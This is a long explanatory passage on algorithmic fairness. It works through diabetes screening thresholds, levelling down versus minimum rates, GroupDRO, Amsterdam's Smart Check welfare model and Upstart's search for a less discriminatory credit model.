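| Equal screening rates (85%) | Threshold falls to about 1% | Threshold rises to about 2.5% |
| Equal rates of missed cases (0.7%) | Threshold falls to 0.9% | Threshold rises to 2.5% |

Without race, the model underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. For example, it estimates a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, whose true risk is close to 2%, so the patient misses a worthwhile test. It estimates 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5, whose true risk is 1.3%, so the patient gets an unnecessary test.

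If the model included race and doctors screened every patient whose diabetes risk was at least 1.5%, they would screen 76% of White, 88% of Black, 90% of Hispanic and 93% of Asian patients. Equalising these rates means testing White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5% while turning away Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5%. Equalising the share of diabetics missed in each group has much the same effect. Screening then misses a smaller share of White diabetics, but the burdens of the extra tests outweigh the benefits for White patients on average.

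Chohlas-Wood and colleagues prefer the single threshold because each patient then gets a test exactly when they can expect to benefit. The United States could afford to screen every adult, so refusing a test to an Asian patient doesn't free one for anyone else.

The average loss to each misjudged patient is small. A testing threshold of 1.5% risk implies that finding one case is worth about 67 tests, so a patient with a 2% risk who goes untested loses, on average, the equivalent of about a third of the burden of one test. The total can still be large in a national programme, and the few people whose diabetes goes unnoticed lose far more than the average.

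Using a single threshold is also justified only if a test is the same burden for every patient and a late diagnosis does the same harm. A test costs more for someone who loses a day's pay to attend, and a late diagnosis may do more harm to someone with poor access to care. As with pretrial detention, such differences could justify a different threshold for each group.

Other objections concern the use of race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that doctors may have good reasons to leave it out, such as guarding against the belief that racial differences are biological. Yang and colleagues point out that race may stand in for other causes of disease, such as socioeconomic status. These links can change with place and time, so a risk estimate that is accurate for one population may mislead doctors elsewhere.

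Label bias can also undermine a single threshold, as it did in the care programme. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives the example of a disease that doctors have historically underdiagnosed in some groups. The diabetes survey included laboratory tests, which reduces this problem, but many hospital data sets record only what doctors noticed.

### When a false positive does harm

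Weerts and colleagues describe a model that decides who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. A constraint that raises a group's true positive rate will usually also lead to more of its healthy members being treated, which may leave the group worse off.

In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of harm in lending, where a false positive is a loan the borrower cannot repay. They generated 100,000 applicants from the credit data that Liu and colleagues used, and made the same assumptions about how repayment and default affect credit scores. They trained several types of classifier with the reductions method under five constraints.

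The constraints worked well by the usual measures. In one model, the gap in approval rates fell from 49 percentage points to less than 1, and most models lost only 1 to 4 points of accuracy. But four of the five constraints (demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal false positive rates) left Black applicants with lower average credit scores than no constraint did. Demographic parity was the worst. The fifth, a constraint on the overall share of wrong decisions, had about the same effect as no constraint. White applicants' results hardly changed.

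The training objective helps to explain this. A classifier trained for accuracy approves people who are more likely than not to repay, but borrowers break even only at a two-thirds chance of repaying, as in the earlier lending model. Extra loans tend to go to people with less than an even chance, so they lower average scores. When Jorgensen and colleagues set the gain and the loss at about 100 points each, the break-even point was 50%, and the same four constraints still did worse than no constraint. With a gain of about 150 and a loss of about 75, the break-even point was one third, and most of the differences shrank.

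These are assumed effects on simulated borrowers, and the calculation ignores any harm from being refused a loan. The differences between constraints also nearly disappeared when Black applicants made up most of the simulated population. The result is a warning about cases where false positives are harmful and the disadvantaged group is small, but it doesn't show that constrained classifiers usually do harm.

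### Whether equality is worth a loss

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argued in 2023 that researchers had made strict equality their default without defending it. A developer who reports only the gap between groups counts 78% for both groups as an improvement on 90% for one and 80% for the other. The three authors accept that someone might be able to justify levelling down in a particular case, but that person would have to measure what each group loses and explain why the loss is acceptable. They found that researchers in the field do not do this.

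Their argument draws on a philosophical problem that Weerts and colleagues trace to Derek Parfit. If equality matters in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when nobody gains. Parfit objects that this seems absurd.

Suppose a hospital can choose between the classifiers below, with 100 sick patients in each group.

| Detected in group A | Detected in group B | Who would choose it |
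|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | Someone who wants the most patients diagnosed (170) |
| 83 | 82 | Someone who wants the best result for the worse-off group |
| 78 | 78 | Someone who wants the smallest gap |

Philosophers call the rule behind the second choice maximin. It allows group A to lose 7 diagnoses so that group B gains 2, but it rules out the third classifier, under which both groups do worse than they could.

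An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several. On this view, equal rates of 78% are better in one way but worse overall. This reply answers Parfit's objection but does not justify a strict constraint. A developer who sets the tolerance at zero gives equality priority over everything else, because no number of extra diagnoses can make up for a gap of one point.

The case for equality is stronger when people compete. In another example from Weerts and colleagues, an employer can offer only a limited number of interviews, so interviewing one applicant means rejecting another. Unequal treatment can also affect how people relate to each other. A hospital that knowingly uses a scanner that works best for one group may give everyone else the impression that they matter less. But Mittelstadt and his co-authors also count stigma and lost solidarity among the harms of levelling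 down. Patients who learn that a hospital has made their diagnoses less accurate to close a gap could reasonably feel that it has shown them little concern.

A loss to the better-off group can also be fair redistribution if someone else receives what it gives up. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live further from court on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides produces 710. This shifts rides from White to Black residents but reduces total appearances, and the researchers see no single correct choice. Places in a hospital care programme are similar because their number is fixed.

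Weerts and colleagues would ask what each person has a claim to. A sick patient has a claim to a correct diagnosis, whichever group they belong to. Lowering the two groups' rates from 90% and 80% to 78% leaves 14 more patients without a correct diagnosis and meets no one else's claim. They also argue that a gap between groups can be a useful sign of unfairness until a developer optimises it, because an algorithm can then shrink the gap without correcting the unfairness behind it.

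### A minimum rate for every group

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "levelling up" by setting a minimum standard for every group. For detection rates, the problem becomes:

minimise error(h)

subject to TPR(g) ≥ k for every group g

If the minimum rate k is 85% in the original example, only group B falls short. Lowering group A's rate can't help meet the constraint, so the classifier has to find at least 5 more sick patients in group B. If finding those 5 causes 12 more false alarms, the classifier makes 7 more errors overall.

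Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, built software that can enforce such minimums on an existing classifier:

1. The developer runs the classifier on patients whose data it did not see in training.
2. The software sorts each group by score and counts the correct and incorrect decisions that each possible threshold would produce.
3. It tries combinations of thresholds, one for each group, and keeps the most accurate combination in which every group meets the minimum.

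The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In one test, the search took less than a second for four groups and 43 seconds for five. An X-ray or a photograph of skin usually comes without a record of the patient's group, so the software can give a neural network a second output that estimates the group. The threshold then depends on which group a patient resembles, which has the same side effects as in the hiring case.

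Using fresh data matters because a large model can memorise its training examples. It then makes no errors on them, so every group has a true positive rate of 100% and a constraint has nothing to correct. Delaney and colleagues show this with data on heart attack patients. The reductions method had no gap in true positive rates during training, but a gap of 11.8 percentage points on new patients. Their own method had a gap of 2.9 points there, and its accuracy was 87% instead of 89%.

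Small groups make it hard to guarantee a minimum, because the detection rate among a few patients varies by chance. Rystrøm and colleagues calculate the rate that a developer should aim for on the held-out data:

target = k + z √( k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n) )

Here m is the number of sick patients from the group in the held-out data, n is the number in the later test, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. When m and n are both 60, a developer has to aim for 84% to be confident of detecting 70% of the sick patients. With 600 patients in each, 74% is enough. A higher target causes more false alarms, so the minimum adds the most false alarms for the groups with the least data.

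Rystrøm and colleagues reduce this problem by training 21 classifiers that share most of one network. Each classifier holds back a different part of the data to set its own minimum, and a majority vote makes the final decision. They tested this on photographs of skin conditions, with only 60 positive examples in the smallest group, and averaged the best accuracy possible at minimums from 50% to 100%. The average was 68%, compared with 51% for a single ordinary network, which is a large improvement but still leaves about a third of the decisions wrong.

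A minimum detection rate does not limit the gap between groups, so rates of 99% and 70% would pass a minimum of 70%. A classifier that declares everyone sick meets any minimum, so the developer also has to limit false alarms, through the objective or a second constraint. Rystrøm and colleagues leave the choice of minimum to whoever deploys the model, case by case, because it depends on how dangerous the disease is and what a false alarm leads to.

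### Training for the worst-off group

Minimax training avoids choosing a minimum rate. It looks for the classifier whose largest group error is as small as possible:

minimise, over classifiers h, the largest error(g, h) of any group g

GroupDRO, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, keeps a weight for each group. After each batch of images, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × the group's current loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 0.3 end up with weights of about 55% and 45%. The next update to the model therefore depends more on the group with the higher loss.

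Zhang and colleagues see advantages in minimax fairness, even though GroupDRO did no better than rebalancing the data. A developer can always turn a minimax classifier into one with equal error rates by making the better-off groups' results worse, but the reverse is much harder. Minimax fairness also avoids the conflicts between calibration and equal error rates, although the developer still has to decide which error to minimise.

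Minimax training allows any harm to other groups, however large, for any gain to the worst-off group, however small, as long as no other group becomes the worst off. If older patients' X-rays are inherently harder to read, the model may lose accuracy on younger patients with very little benefit to older ones. Wrong labels can cause the same problem, since a group with many of them will have a high loss however good the classifier is. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend finding out why a gap exists before trying to close it, and choosing a model in which no group could do better without another doing worse.

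## Amsterdam's welfare check: choosing one definition and deploying it

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a fairness definition and retrained the model to meet it, but in live use the model wrongly flagged people from the groups that the first version had favoured. A chest X-ray model can similarly treat groups equally at the hospital that developed it and unequally at another.

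### A model meant to reduce investigations

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

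The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation.

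The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case had been worth investigating. City officials admitted that this judgment was partly a matter of interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the labels would be biased and the model would learn that bias.

Most of what is known about the model's errors comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run and received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the organisation knows of. The analysis therefore relies on the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

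### Wrong flags as a share of the whole group

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate has a smaller denominator, since it counts only people who did not warrant an investigation. Lighthouse Reports sometimes calls the share a rate, but the two can differ widely:

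false positive share = false positive rate × proportion of the group not warranting investigation

These are the figures for the first version of the model. The third row follows from the second and fourth.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Did not warrant investigation | 53% | 40% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
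| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants as measured by the false positive share, but against Dutch applicants as measured by the last row, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

Suppose the city had brought both false positive shares to 14%. The false positive rate would then be 14/0.53, or about 26%, for Dutch applicants and 14/0.40, or about 35%, for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would still be about a third more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. The definition allows this because applicants who had done nothing wrong make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group, so a larger fraction of them can be flagged before the false positive share reaches 14%.

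The difference is large here because about half of these cases warranted investigation. It would be much smaller among ordinary applicants. If 5% of Dutch and 7% of non-Dutch applicants warranted investigation, wrongly flagging 14% of all applicants in each group would mean false positive rates of 14.7% and 15.1%.

The city chose the share because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. It rejected equalising the proportion of wrong flags, arguing that this mainly measured the model's efficiency.

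The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses similar reasoning in a decision tree for the city's developers. If a decision can hurt people, the developer asks whose risk of error matters most. The tree leads to the false positive share if the answer is everyone in the group, the false positive rate if it is people who did nothing wrong, and the proportion of flags that are wrong if it is the people flagged. The handbook adds that the share is practical because it requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group. A welfare office usually doesn't know how many of the people it didn't investigate had made errors, so it can't calculate a false positive rate reliably.

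However, the tree leads to these measures only if developers trust their labels. Otherwise, it leads to a method based on cause and effect. According to the handbook, developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets. Smart Check's labels were doubtful, since officials knew they depended on interpretation. If investigators had wrongly found fault with some non-Dutch applicants, the city would have counted those flags as correct, and the group's false positive share would have looked lower than it was.

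*Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) reports that Dutch public bodies have produced several such guides in response to concern about discrimination by algorithms. The Amsterdam handbook is careful but mixes up two measures. It describes equalised odds correctly in words, but its formula divides correct flags by all flags, which gives precision.

### Reweighting the records

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

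The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before deploying a model. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team then changed how much each training record counted, depending on nationality and label. The standard way of doing this, like resampling, aims to make group and label unrelated in the training data. In an invented example with 100 people in each group, 40 Western and 60 non-Western applicants warranted investigation.

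1. The developer counts the records for each combination of group and label.
2. They work out what each count would be without that link, here 50 in every case.
3. They divide this number by the actual count to get a weight.
4. They train the model on the weighted records.

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted investigation | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Did not warrant investigation | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

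Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. Wrongly flagging non-Western applicants now counted for more, and missing problems in their files counted for less.

The reductions method also weights records, but it keeps adjusting the weights until the gap in the model's decisions is within the tolerance. Reweighting sets the weights once, from the data alone. It doesn't enforce a tolerance, so the developer has to test the resulting model to find out whether the reweighting worked.

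The weights also suit a different goal from the one the city chose. A constraint on the false positive share would change the weights only of people who did not warrant investigation, since nobody else can be wrongly flagged. The city also reduced the weight of non-Western applicants who did warrant it. This lowers the scores of people with similar files, so it can reduce wrong flags, but partly by reducing the training penalty for missing non-Western applicants who warrant investigation.

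The city could have constrained the share directly. Because the share is an average over everyone in a group, the reductions method can limit the gap between groups. The handbook generally recommends intervening during training when an organisation builds its own model, as Amsterdam did. But the method's guarantee covers only new people from the same population as the training data, so the constraint might not have prevented what happened next.

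In testing, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and the model seemed fairer than the caseworkers. It was also 20% more accurate than they were at identifying applications worth investigating, according to internal tests.

Two other gaps grew. The proportion of wrong flags now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference also increased. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

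The effect on parents may have arisen because the model was not given nationality. As in the hiring case, a model without this information can favour a group only through features its members tend to share, so the new weights also change the scores of other people with similar or contrasting files. Lighthouse Reports did not establish that this was the cause.

### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though city documents give April as the start. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee first checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The first check may therefore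 have spared some wrongly flagged applicants an investigation.

The biases had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The city's own summary is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. A comparison with earlier months would mix the model's effect with any change in who applied.

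The project's managers wanted about another year of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

### Why the biases may have reversed

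The number of investigations is the easiest of the problems to explain. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the model's scores were accurate for a population in which half of cases warrant investigation, but the true rate among applicants was 7% and nothing else differed. An applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of warranting investigation, and a threshold that seemed reasonable on the training data would flag far too many people.

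Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have raised the threshold. This would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but not necessarily made them equal across groups.

A change in population could explain the reversal, because the city fitted its correction to past cases. Suppose an uncorrected model wrongly flags 18% of non-Western and 14% of Western applicants in old data, and reweighting moves both figures to 16%. If the uncorrected model would have wrongly flagged 15% of both groups among new applicants, the same 2-point shifts produce 13% for non-Western and 17% for Western applicants, a bias in the other direction. The applications used for testing also dated from the Covid-19 pandemic, which the city's handbook cites as an example of an event that makes older data less useful for prediction.

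This explanation works better for nationality than for sex. The city did not reweight by sex, so the reversal between men and women would have to be a side effect or have another cause.

Subjective labels might also explain some of the change. A flag counts as wrong only if an employee decides that the application did not need investigating. If employees found fault more readily with migrants, fewer of the flags on migrants would count as wrong, and more of the wrong flags would appear to fall on Dutch applicants. The pilot's pattern resembled the one in the caseworkers' decisions. But experts who judged the first model's flags found the opposite pattern, so biased judgements cannot easily explain the whole change unless the judgements changed too.

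Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be about 17%. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the model treated men and women alike, so it is weak evidence of bias against women. Lighthouse Reports describes the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants as substantial, so chance is a less convincing explanation there.

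A longer trial with a higher threshold might have distinguished between these explanations, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that the city already suspected of bias. The city could have reduced that risk by running the model alongside caseworkers without acting on its output, but it would then have known the outcome only for people whom the caseworkers chose to investigate.

### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

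When groups differ in how often they warrant investigation, the impossibility theorems rule out closing all the fairness gaps at once with an imperfect model, but not narrowing all of them. Lighthouse Reports goes further, stating that narrowing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in flagging, in the proportion of wrong flags, or in both. This did happen with one of the measures when Amsterdam reweighted its data, but it is not a mathematical law.

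The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly ignored one in ten flags on non-Dutch applicants. It would have flagged fewer of them, and wrongly flagged fewer, but the same proportion of the remaining flags would be wrong. Suppose it had also used better data to avoid 10 of every 137 wrong flags on Dutch applicants.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in points | Flagged | False positive rate | Proportion of wrong flags |
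|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 18.5 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| One in ten non-Dutch flags ignored | 13.2 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| Fewer wrong Dutch flags as well | 14.2 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

In the second row, two gaps narrow and the third stays the same. In the last row, all three are narrower than at the start. The example shows that a developer whose model has large gaps on every measure may be able to narrow them all before having to choose between measures. Ignoring flags at random would still be a poor policy, because the city would miss real problems and openly treat people differently by nationality.

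There is also no theorem showing that helping one group must hurt another, such as parents. The city could have included parents in its tests and constrained their false positive share too, but each added constraint can reduce accuracy and requires enough data on the group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that even after reweighting, the model could be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. With 1,600 applications, a test of such small subgroups would have been very imprecise.

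### Who should choose

The people Smart Check would assess had a say in its design but not in whether the city used it. In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to treating age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

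The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city was informing them, not asking them to vote. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have approved the project, because its members feared another scandal.

The Participation Council's main objection would apply even to a model that satisfied the city's definition perfectly, because a constraint on the gap between groups does not limit how many people the city investigates without cause. If Smart Check wrongly flagged 14% of every group, it would wrongly flag 140 of every 1,000 applicants, while about 30 of the 1,000 would have committed fraud.

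The city's handbook cites Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) for the claim that demographic parity comes closest to people's idea of fairness. Demographic parity would have meant flagging Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate, but the city chose a different definition.

A different measure would also have changed which group seemed worse off. Suppose the city had flagged 40% of each group, and the proportion of wrong flags in each had stayed as it was in the first model. Dutch applicants would bear more of the burden by the city's measure, with a false positive share of about 16%, compared with 13% for non-Dutch applicants. But the false positive rate would be 30% for Dutch and 33% for non-Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be more likely to be flagged.

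People who answer a general survey may never face a welfare investigation, and preferring one definition of fairness over another does not mean they approve of the model. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* (2024), argue that disadvantaged groups should help frame and assess fairness interventions. Amsterdam's closest equivalent was the Participation Council, which rejected the project.

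### Whether a fairness test makes a harmful use acceptable

Keswani and Celis distinguish two legal principles. Anti-classification requires decisions to be independent of protected attributes. Anti-subordination requires policies to reduce the disadvantages some groups face, even if this means treating groups differently. They argue that most fairness constraints follow anti-classification. A constraint can make one component of an unjust system look neutral, which helps the system's owner defend the whole system and makes broader reform less likely. Their main examples are predictive policing and tools that predict reoffending. They say developers of the New York police's Patternizr tool could advertise it as unbiased without addressing deeper problems in policing.

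Some of what happened in Amsterdam fits this argument. The team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not correct its bias. De Koning said of the results after reweighting, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The model's entry in the city's public register listed more equal treatment of groups as an advantage. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended safeguard and still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

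But the same kind of test also ended the project. If the city had not measured errors by group, it might have kept the model or never noticed the reversal. A critic who claims that the fairness work legitimised Smart Check overall would need evidence that the city would otherwise have abandoned it sooner. Keswani and Celis think that a better choice of measure and tolerance, together with audits and wider reforms, can help disadvantaged groups in some settings, but that a fairness constraint is unlikely to be enough in areas with a long history of discrimination.

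The city argued in its defence that its caseworkers were biased too. When it stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans.

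This is a good reason to compare a model with the process it would replace, not with perfection. In the pilot, Smart Check had much the same biases as the caseworkers and, according to Lighthouse Reports, was little or no better at finding problems. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases, but by mid-2025 it had postponed publication several times.

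## Upstart's credit model: the search for a less discriminatory version

Amsterdam chose a fairness definition and tried to train a model that met it, whereas US lenders often decide how much accuracy they can give up, then look for the model with the smallest gap between groups within that limit. Their approach follows from the last step of a disparate-impact claim, which is to determine whether another model would serve the business about as well with a smaller disparity. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. One search for such a model, involving the US online lending platform Upstart, has an unusually detailed public record and ended in a dispute over how to interpret "about as well".

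### The complaint

Upstart's models use machine learning and unconventional data, including where applicants went to college, to approve and price consumer loans for partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

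Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' incomes, adjusted so that minority-serving institutions had the same average as the rest. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 would then count the same as another college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average. Relman Colfax did not test the effect of this change. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, takes no position on the original complaint.

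### How the monitor measured the gap

Upstart's model predicts each applicant's chances of defaulting and of repaying early. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart refuses anyone whose rate would be above every eligible bank's maximum.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) compares groups by the ratio of their approval rates, as the four-fifths rule does, but with a stricter cut-off of 0.90. A lower ratio triggered a search for alternatives. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below the cut-off, both in early 2021 and a year later. The public reports omit the exact ratios. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but these differences were below the monitor's threshold for prices.

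Approvals and prices depend on each other. A bank with a low maximum interest rate rejects applicants whom a bank with a higher maximum would approve and charge more. Constraining approvals alone could therefore shift a gap between groups from approvals to prices.

The monitor did not adjust the ratio for creditworthiness. Doing so would have assumed that the current model's criteria were necessary, and the search was meant to test whether other criteria would work. A low ratio therefore did not prove discrimination, but it was a reason to search.

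### Training many models and choosing one

A developer can produce alternatives by training with a penalty on the approval gap and trying many values of its weight λ. The developer then measures each model's error and gap on people outside the training data, and plots the results. Any model that another model beats on both measures drops out. The remaining points form a curve along which a smaller gap costs more accuracy, and the developer picks one by solving:

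minimise gap(h)

subject to error(h) ≤ error(current model) + τ

Here τ is the tolerated loss of accuracy. The search minimizes the gap while limiting the error, the reverse of training under a fairness constraint, so the argument is about how much accuracy to give up rather than how much inequality to allow.

Training with the penalty requires data on race, and many US lenders fear that using such data would be disparate treatment. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors, and found that many lenders keep the data from the people who build their models. Some modellers are told that they have to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One institution gives its modellers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could extract much of the hidden information.

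Most lenders in the study therefore used a cruder search, removing one input at a time and retraining. A few trained thousands of models and chose the fairest among those within 1 to 2% of the best performance. Relman Colfax also searched without a penalty. It retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of inputs and training settings, then compared accuracy and approval ratios. It used estimates of race to choose among the models, but not as an input to any of them.

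### Two candidates and a disagreement

Upstart judged its models by an error score that covered both default and early repayment. To estimate this score, the company split its data into parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the others. With five parts, the average score had a standard error of 10 points, so a different sample of borrowers would typically change it by about that much. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) argues that Upstart accepts this uncertainty whenever it deploys a model, so a court might well find that an alternative up to 10 points worse serves the business equally well.

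The search produced two models of particular interest:

| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which biases them against any alternative. The monitor found that all three models overpredicted default, and no one knows whether the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid. Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying defaulters, which eases the worry that its extra loans would harm borrowers. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor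 recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

Upstart objected to the 10-point allowance. The company compares two models on the same test data, at least 15 times, and checks whether one is consistently better. This method detects differences in accuracy more sensitively, because data that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. Upstart added that its business depends on accuracy, since banks and investors can take their money elsewhere.

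Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one test, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. But the analysts had used data from 2019 and later to decide which inputs to drop, so the early 2019 result was not a clean test on unseen loans.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point. Upstart had accepted nearly every other recommendation, including one to search for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's approval ratio was below 0.90. Relman Colfax warned that alternatives usually score a little worse because developers have optimised the current model for the score used in the comparison. A lender that tolerates no loss could run an elaborate search and almost never adopt an alternative.

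### A verdict that depends on the tolerance

Suppose a lender tests three models on 10,000 past borrowers. The current model misclassifies 10% of them and has an approval ratio of 0.80. Model B misclassifies 10.2% and has a ratio of 0.88, and Model C misclassifies 10.8% and has a ratio of 0.94.

The standard error of the current model's error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. Under a rule like Relman Colfax's, the lender would adopt B, which is 0.2 points worse, but not C.

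A paired comparison can give a different answer. Suppose only the current model is right about 60 borrowers, and only B is right about 40. B makes 20 more mistakes, and chance would typically produce a difference of about √100, or 10. A difference twice that size is unlikely to be luck, so a lender that tolerates no measurable loss rejects B. If the numbers were 120 and 100, B would still make 20 more mistakes, but chance would typically produce a difference of about 15, and the lender could no longer show that B was worse.

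| Rule | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable loss, with 60 and 40 disagreements for B | Reject | Reject |
| Loss within one standard error, 10,000 borrowers | Adopt | Reject |
| Loss within one standard error, 40,000 borrowers | Reject | Reject |
| Loss of up to 1 percentage point | Adopt | Adopt |

The third row points to a weakness in the monitor's rule, which requires a lender with poor data to accept a larger loss than one with good data. Four times as much data halves the standard error to 0.15 points, so the lender rejects B, although neither model has changed. Relman Colfax itself calculated that using 15 test parts would have reduced Upstart's allowance from 10 points to about 5, which Model 2 would still have met.

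A fixed limit based on business practice avoids this. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance falls by 5%, and Relman Colfax suggests that they would struggle to call the same loss unacceptable when it reduces a racial gap. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that lenders often accept a loss as a model ages but reject it when it would make the model fairer, and that fairness staff and modellers usually negotiate the limit case by case.

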